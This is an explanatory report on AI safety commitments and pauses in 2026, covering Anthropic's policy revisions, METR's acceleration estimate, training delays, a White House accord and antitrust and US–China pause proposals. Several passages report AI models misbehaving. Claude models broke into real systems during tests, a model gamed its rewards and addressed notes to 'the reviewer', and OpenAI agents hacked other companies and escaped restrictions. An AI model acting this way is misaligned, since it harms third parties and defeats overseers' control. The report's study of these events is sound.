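According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Others now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Critics also asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

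Anthropic's worry about a lone pause is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023, when the company already had strong competitors. If the promise was worth keeping only when others made it too, it was worth little when Anthropic published it. In the company's defence, the policy had always committed it to regular updates, and Anthropic changed the text openly instead of ignoring it. Rules written in 2023 for models that nobody had built were also likely to fit badly in places.

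The argument against a lone pause depends on nobody else reacting to it. If a leading company stopped and published the test results that had alarmed it, governments might act, and competitors might find similar problems in their own models. But the results would have to convince specialists at other companies. Competitors would probably carry on if the company made only a vague statement that safeguards were inadequate.

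### Why the promise gets harder to keep

A promise to pause at a distant threshold costs a company little when it is made. Suppose a company thinks there is a one in ten chance that it will have to pause within three years, and that the pause would cost $1 billion. The expected cost of the promise is $100 million, and the company may gain more than that in public trust and in recruits who care about safety. If it reaches the threshold after three years and has grown twentyfold, the same pause will cost a certain $20 billion. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic has grown enormously. Its stock market debut on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

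The company can also rewrite the promise before it has to keep it. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from that year, about one a month from February. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the recent changes. Anthropic declared that threshold met in November. A revision can tighten a rule as well as loosen it, but outsiders cannot rely much on a rule that its author may change at any time. A country leaving the test-ban treaty of 1963 had to give three months' notice, whereas Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect.

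### The August risk report

Zinner explains that Anthropic could meet the threshold for automated research in two ways. It might build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the pace of progress might double, so that models improve in one year as much as they otherwise would in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast can be enough.

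In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it considered a higher figure "plausible". The evaluator METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

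METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The public wording was therefore defensible, but readers could easily have thought the company was further from the threshold than it was.

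On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some AI training, though it had argued earlier that month that it did not need to pause. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) describes a halt of several weeks to the riskier kinds of RL on unreleased models. The halt followed incidents, disclosed in late July, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic could consistently reject a general pause while stopping part of its training, but the partial pause had probably begun before the company made its argument, and the public did not know about it.

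### METR's estimate in November

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main evidence comes from an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

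METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. He also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

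These figures are good evidence that Anthropic had sped up, but they don't show whether its pace had doubled, because a factor of two is well inside the range of uncertainty. That requires a judgment, which the policy leaves to Anthropic itself.

Outsiders cannot easily check the judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers go faster. Any company that wants to persuade its competitors to slow down faces this problem, because the best evidence that AI is accelerating research may also show them how to do it.

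### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic disclosed its decision in a securities filing on 10 November. It had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. According to Zinner, the company did not also announce this in its newsroom or on its policy page. In a document dated 9 November about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true because the filing concerned the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

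Acting on a forecast is reasonable because test scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it. In an amendment filed on 2 November, Anthropic had admitted that it had "in the past not identified" a speed-up until afterwards. But Anthropic did not name the future models it meant, and it gave no figure or date for the speed-up it was expecting.

Under its 2023 promise, Anthropic would have had to pause if it reached a new level without the matching safeguards. For this threshold, the current policy instead sets out plans for closer monitoring of AI development, ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests and public progress reports. None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop training.

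Stopping at this particular threshold is also harder because a company reaches it when its pace of progress has doubled or soon will. If its competitors have sped up in the same way, a week's halt then loses as much ground as a two-week halt did before. A leader that is pulling away can stop for longer without losing its lead.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay on 30 November in a long essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which he wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It had therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January. The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no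 incident had prompted the delay, and the passage does not mention the threshold.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". He estimated that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. By those figures, the six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China if all other work stopped too.

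Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic continued its smaller research projects during the delay, which Amodei expected to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Customers could still use all the current Claude models, including two released on 9 November. But Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, RL and inference to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had moved in recent months. Amodei disclosed that the company had held back the general release of new frontier models until it improved its defences against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model until it had done more tests.

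Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026) describes this in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

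Such a wait has a greater effect as progress gets faster. If a company needs 120 days to build each generation, waiting 14 days before using the new model to help build the next one adds at most 12 percent to the cycle. If AI cuts the cycle to 30 days, the same wait adds up to 47 percent. The actual delay is smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports. One day's price soon after a stock market debut is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The delay also did not affect the company's existing products, and a halt that stopped sales would test investors much more severely.

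### Slowing down or stopping

In September, Amodei had called for companies and governments to slow AI development together. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), distinguishes slowing from pausing, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing this, he writes, it "would stop". But he is convinced that the industry must now slow down enough to steer safely.

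He also defends Anthropic's place at the front of the race. He argues that a company that adopts good safety practices can push others to copy them, partly because recruits and customers prefer such a company, and that it has more influence when it leads. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

Amodei's proposed legislation would let the government block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. This resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but it would apply to every company, and Anthropic could not rewrite it. The proposal is fairly consistent with his long-standing doubts about stopping alone, since a law would remove the main one, at least among American companies. His statement that Anthropic "would stop" is much vaguer than the 2023 promise because it depends only on what the company believes.

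The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay but rejects its position on pausing. In his view, making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. He wants developers to pause research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations fail and China is determined to race, he would have them resume as slowly as they can without losing to it.

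Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the safety research will take. On Amodei's figures, the United States could slow down for a year at most before China caught up, unless China slowed too or tighter limits on its access to chips lengthened the American lead. A year might be enough if good engineering and moderate caution can make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent system, so there isn't much evidence for a forecast of either one year or ten. Slowing too briefly is the worse mistake, though, because a country that slows for too long can speed up again.

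In Lifland's model, the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the company can start its run in January with better methods than it had in November. He estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up for the whole period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

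These estimates depend heavily on a model of events that have not happened, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. They are also compatible with Amodei's claim that the delay is substantial, because a competitor may gain several weeks in the race to release the next model even if the most dangerous systems arrive only a few days later.

### What a delay can show about a halt

Anthropic postponed the run before it began, so nobody had to abandon a half-trained model, and the chips could do other work in the meantime. The Tsar found it similarly easy to cancel general mobilization on 29 July 1914, because the order had not yet left the telegraph office. Anthropic's delay therefore shows very little about whether it could stop a large pretraining run halfway through.

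Some of Anthropic's earlier decisions are better evidence of whether it can halt. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning (RL) on a model called Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to game its rewards and wrote notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that had no reviewer. Engineers restored a saved copy from before the behavior appeared and changed the tasks. In April the company froze all changes to its RL tasks for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. Together with the August pause, these cases show that Anthropic can interrupt RL and give up some finished work. But each was a repair to part of the program, and none stopped a large pretraining run.

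The delay is more informative about the strategic obstacle. OpenAI had stopped after models escaped their restrictions, when continuing would have been hard to defend. Anthropic delayed its run without such an emergency and without a promise from its competitors to wait. That is some evidence that a leading company will accept a small competitive loss for safety, though OpenAI's stops that autumn had reduced the loss.

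Even this depends on the delay being real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. The question is fair, because the company had released new models in September, October and November. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could check more directly by comparing the run's original schedule with what the company did.

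In an interview after the August pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already complained about "ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. Anthropic had come closer to this internally that spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and set strict conditions each team had to meet before returning. Amodei has said only that the delay to the January run will continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

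## The American companies' attempt at a joint slowdown, 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone when to pause or delay training. From June 2026 the leading American AI companies also discussed slowing down together, because each feared that a competitor would overtake it if it slowed alone. By the end of November their leaders had publicly endorsed slower development and signed an accord on safety controls with President Trump, but they had not agreed on how much to slow down.

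### The June call and the employees' letter

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report warning that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) summarizes its evidence. Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software in May, and the company's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development.

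Anthropic attached strict conditions to a pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's statement that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms. They would also have to agree in advance on what would start and end the pause, and who would judge. No such arrangement existed, so Anthropic had not yet committed to stopping anything. Five days later it released two new models.

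The call won little support at first. Two days before it, OpenAI had argued that elected governments, not any single company, should set the pace of AI development. There was also a discouraging precedent from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all developers to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused.

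Opinion shifted after OpenAI's agents broke into two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, in July. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signers acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording.

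The letter was not binding, but it showed that many of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown wanted one. The Kaiser and the Tsar, by contrast, had faced generals who opposed stopping.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei proposed a plan for slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. The second is that the Hugging Face incident alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

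Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models are much more useful to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
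2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the evaluators had started work by the time Amodei wrote his second essay in November. Their presence alone does not slow anything, but companies would find it hard to rely on a shared limit if they could not check whether their competitors were keeping to it.

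The heads of three competing companies endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details still needed work. Their statements included no date, speed or penalty for going too fast.

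David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down immediately, without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In Schelling's game of surprise attack, each side prefers to wait as long as it expects the other to wait. If the AI companies are in Schelling's game, they mainly need evidence that the others have slowed, which outside evaluators could provide. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that knew its competitors had slowed would speed up, so the companies would need penalties as well. Anthropic's June statement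 describes a company that would wait if others did, but nobody can be sure it would until the others have slowed down.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, while OpenAI's second training pause was still under way, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord asks each developer of frontier models to set up. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

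The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord leaves open that these measures could become law, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord is more specific than the statements of 12 September. If a signer has no outside auditor a year from now, the public can reasonably say it broke its word. But the accord does not limit the pace of development, so a company could set up all four layers and still train new models faster than before.

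The board committee may be the most useful part. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that hears directly from safety teams and auditors could learn of such warnings even if executives dismissed them.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each new capability threshold.

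Altman and Brockman go further than Amodei in one part of their argument. They think that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

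In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a way of measuring progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions. A common measure would help companies agree on a limit, but they would still have to choose a number and decide who could raise it. Downes would be right if each company could raise the limit whenever it grew more confident in its own safeguards, but the limit could delay a company that wanted to go faster if an outside body had to approve each increase.

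### Why a joint pause may be illegal

The companies could have gone further on 12 September by agreeing on a date and a speed, but American antitrust law gives them a strong reason not to. The Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal in themselves (*per se*), whatever the justification. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that courts might put a joint pause in this group, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell certain products.

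Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the danger is catastrophic and mostly threatens people who are not their customers.

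The legal risk also depends on how the pause works. Felstead goes through the four versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023:

| Form of the pause | Antitrust risk | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Competitors may carry on |
| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor | Moderate, because one company's failed test holds back the others | The companies must all accept the auditor |
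| The companies sign an agreement with each other | High, and possibly illegal *per se* | Lawyers may advise against signing |
| A law requires the pause | Very low | Congress must pass it |

Felstead points out that the provisions most likely to make a pause hold also carry the most legal risk. Firm commitments, warnings to competitors, inspections and penalties would all help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. The vague wording of the September statements was bad for safety but probably legally prudent.

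On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the four leaders had made an illegal deal, largely through their public statements on 12 September, and that slower progress would make the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer said that AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies controlled safety through private agreements.

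The subscribers may have trouble proving an agreement if their main evidence is that three people praised an essay. But even a weak case can be expensive to fight. Companies that lose an antitrust case can owe three times the damage they caused, and other customers may also sue.

Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his September essay asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies could start work without waiting for an exemption or a new law. He was right about much of that work, because a company can slow its own training or invite evaluators without any agreement.

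A waiver that was only a federal promise not to prosecute would also protect the companies less than Amodei might hope. Felstead notes that such a promise does not bind state attorneys general, and the subscribers' suit shows that private customers can sue too. Congress could protect the companies more fully. In March, Felstead had proposed in Lawfare that safety cooperation be given legal safe harbors, along with official guidance that courts should judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened a public inquiry into how competitors may work together.

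Other kinds of cooperation could start sooner. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint safety tests, information sharing and pooled resources. These would not limit what anyone sells, so they should be easier to defend than a pause, although fear of antitrust trouble may discourage them too.

On 12 November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division also faced a lawsuit in San Francisco from Public Citizen and other nonprofits (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The nonprofits want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. As evidence they cite the company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

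If the nonprofits won, the antitrust problem would mostly disappear, since companies that obey a court order are not conspiring. But such an order would be a very large step for a court to take under a consumer protection law, and it would not bind developers in China. The two suits also give company lawyers a reason to discourage public warnings, because plaintiffs in both have used the leaders' statements against them.

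### What a slowdown would cost

A joint slowdown would cost each company less than pausing alone for the same length of time. Customers would have less reason to leave, because no competitor in the agreement would have a much better model to sell them. The companies could also keep earning money from their chips by running existing models.

The money already spent on chips and buildings is a poor reason to keep training, because the companies cannot get most of it back whether they continue or stop. Research on escalation of commitment suggests that people often treat such spending as a reason to continue, but a board can learn to ignore it.

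Payments still due are a more serious matter. Anthropic has committed to pay about $71 billion over the next year, which is roughly $1.4 billion a week, or about $8 billion during its six-week delay. A delay does not add to that bill, but a long slowdown would limit the revenue growth Anthropic was counting on to pay it. Cancelling the looser contracts would leave the company with less computing power for customers too.

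Lenders are exposed as well. In *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part could spread to others. Borrowers have to pay interest on the agreed date, even if their shareholders can wait an extra year for profits.

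Share prices depend even more on fast growth. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and by September its draft prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion. OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth is in the same shares. If those shares fell by 30 percent, Americans would lose about a tenth of their wealth. The category of shares that depend on AI is loosely defined, and a modest slowdown might not cause such a fall. But a president who watches the stock market has a reason to oppose a long halt even if every AI company wants one.

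Altman has said that OpenAI will not go public in 2026 because it has too much safety work to do and can do it better as a private company. Anthropic went ahead with its listing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before the company announced its training delay, and recovered on the news.

### Orders from the government

A government order could solve several of these problems, since it could apply to every American developer and companies that obeyed it would have little to fear from antitrust law. But the Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version cut the period for this voluntary review from 90 days to 30. In September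 Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

The administration has nevertheless used its power against one company. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department remove two restrictions from its contract, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defense secretary declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Fudan University reports that Anthropic went to court and said the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. These actions affected Anthropic's sales but did not require it to stop training.

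The evidence for a more drastic order is thin. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an opinion article by Muhammad Amir published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, mentions in a single sentence that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Amir writes that the company could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and that it said people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability with competitors' systems. He does not say how quickly Anthropic complied or when the suspension ended.

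If Amir is right, Anthropic could stop supplying its best models when the government told it to, so the machinery did not prevent a halt. The order would still have done little about the danger if competitors' models had the same weakness. And because it would have halted the use of finished models, it is little evidence of whether the government could stop a training run it did not know about.

### Whose interests a slowdown serves

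Critics suspected commercial motives from the start. Anthropic filed confidential papers for its stock listing on 1 June and published its report calling for a pause option three days later. Fudan University argues that the report also advertised how advanced Anthropic's models were, just when the company wanted to impress investors. Holger Mueller, a technology analyst, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead or slow its competitors while it caught up.

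The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues more broadly that safety rules protect established companies. It compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that nobody can sell cheaper generics. Sacks has similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to suppress cheaper open-source models.

This criticism is stronger against some proposals than others. Requirements for audits and evaluations would cost a small company proportionally more, since it may need nearly as many auditors and evaluators as a large one. Limiting how fast the most advanced models can improve should have the opposite effect, because it holds back the leaders while smaller companies catch up. Anthropic's June report warned about this. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on smaller companies by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

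The leaders may have had political reasons too. When they made their statements, the midterm elections were 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others. A company can also cite safety as the reason for a delay it needs for other reasons, such as an unfinished product. But people can sincerely fear a danger and also want to influence the law that deals with it.

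Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, questioned the danger itself, calling the June report a "bait and switch" because its evidence was mostly about programming tools that people supervised, not AI improving itself. That objection was reasonable in June but is weaker now. In a November assessment, METR attributed most of a large speed-up in Anthropic's model development to AI, though people still direct the work.

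The better evidence against charges of bad faith is what the companies have given up. After Sacks's dare, OpenAI stopped much of its most advanced work for days and shelved a model it had planned to sell, and Anthropic put off its next large training run. Both acted without waiting for a law or an antitrust waiver, but neither persuaded a competitor to agree to the same limits.

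## Proposals for a pause between the United States and China

An agreement among American AI companies to slow down would not bind their competitors in China. The American companies could halt briefly without taking those competitors into account, but a long halt might let China take the lead. Several groups have therefore designed ways for the two countries to stop together, or to stop each other. The nuclear powers did something similar in their test moratorium of 1958–61, but a secret training run would be harder to detect than a nuclear test because it leaves no radioactive dust for foreign aircraft to collect.

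### How long the United States could stop alone

Estimates of the American lead differ partly because they measure different things. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in a state-run newspaper, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Both estimates can be right, because gaining a few points on a test may take months of work. The nine-month figure is also a forecast based on the assumption that new American restrictions will hurt.

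One of these restrictions took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies now need a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. Chinese developers had used data centers abroad to rent Nvidia chips they could not import. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more.

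*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is roughly the size of the American lead, so the estimate assumes that Chinese companies would keep advancing at their usual pace after the Americans stopped.

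Chinese companies might progress more slowly if American companies stopped improving their models, because they would soon have nothing better to copy. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one). The AI Futures Project has suggested that a follower four to eight months behind might need about 12 months to catch a leader that had halted.

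The United States could therefore halt alone for six months to a year before China caught up. That is plenty of time for delays like those of 2026, but much less than the many years Lifland thinks safety research will take.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A, the most detailed plan for a joint slowdown, as a story in which the American government makes wise choices and other countries pursue their own interests. The announcement of *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal to slow down.

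In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They declare their computing power and stop all new training while they set up inspections. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a limit on how capable models may become, which both countries raise at the same time. In 2035 they pause at AI about as good as the best human experts. They spend the next five years using it for safety research and other work, and move on to superintelligence only in 2040.

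The plan also makes all AI research public, though not the weights of the most advanced models. Companies in both countries could then see how others build their systems and object to anything dangerous. Dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed some of the plan's text, explains why the plan does not call for stopping AI permanently. A treaty may collapse, as the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia did. A country that has hidden some chips might eventually build a dangerous system with them. Chips and methods keep improving, so a small laboratory may one day be able to train what now takes a data center the size of a town. The planners therefore want to finish the safety research before any of this happens.

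The AI Futures Project calls a full stop Plan S. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial guide, the planners would prefer Plan S if they expected the agreement to last and thought more capable models would not help much with safety research. They believe even a good version of Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Lifland gives the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an example of Plan S. The institute is a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers could make it safe, but people could keep using existing models.

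The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council and press every other country to join. According to the proposal, a pact between the two alone would fail within a couple of years, when the next closest country caught up.

The treaty would limit training by counting FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring only for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so training an equivalent model by the same methods would be illegal.

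Anyone owning more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold, above which training needs approval, in a week, but would need about two years to reach the level at which training is banned. A small group could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but would struggle to train anything near today's frontier.

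Better methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing, so the treaty would also ban some research. This is its biggest difference from Plan A, which calls for publishing research instead. A ban slows everyone down, but it gives scientists a reason to work in secret. Open research is easier to monitor, but it also helps anyone with hidden chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

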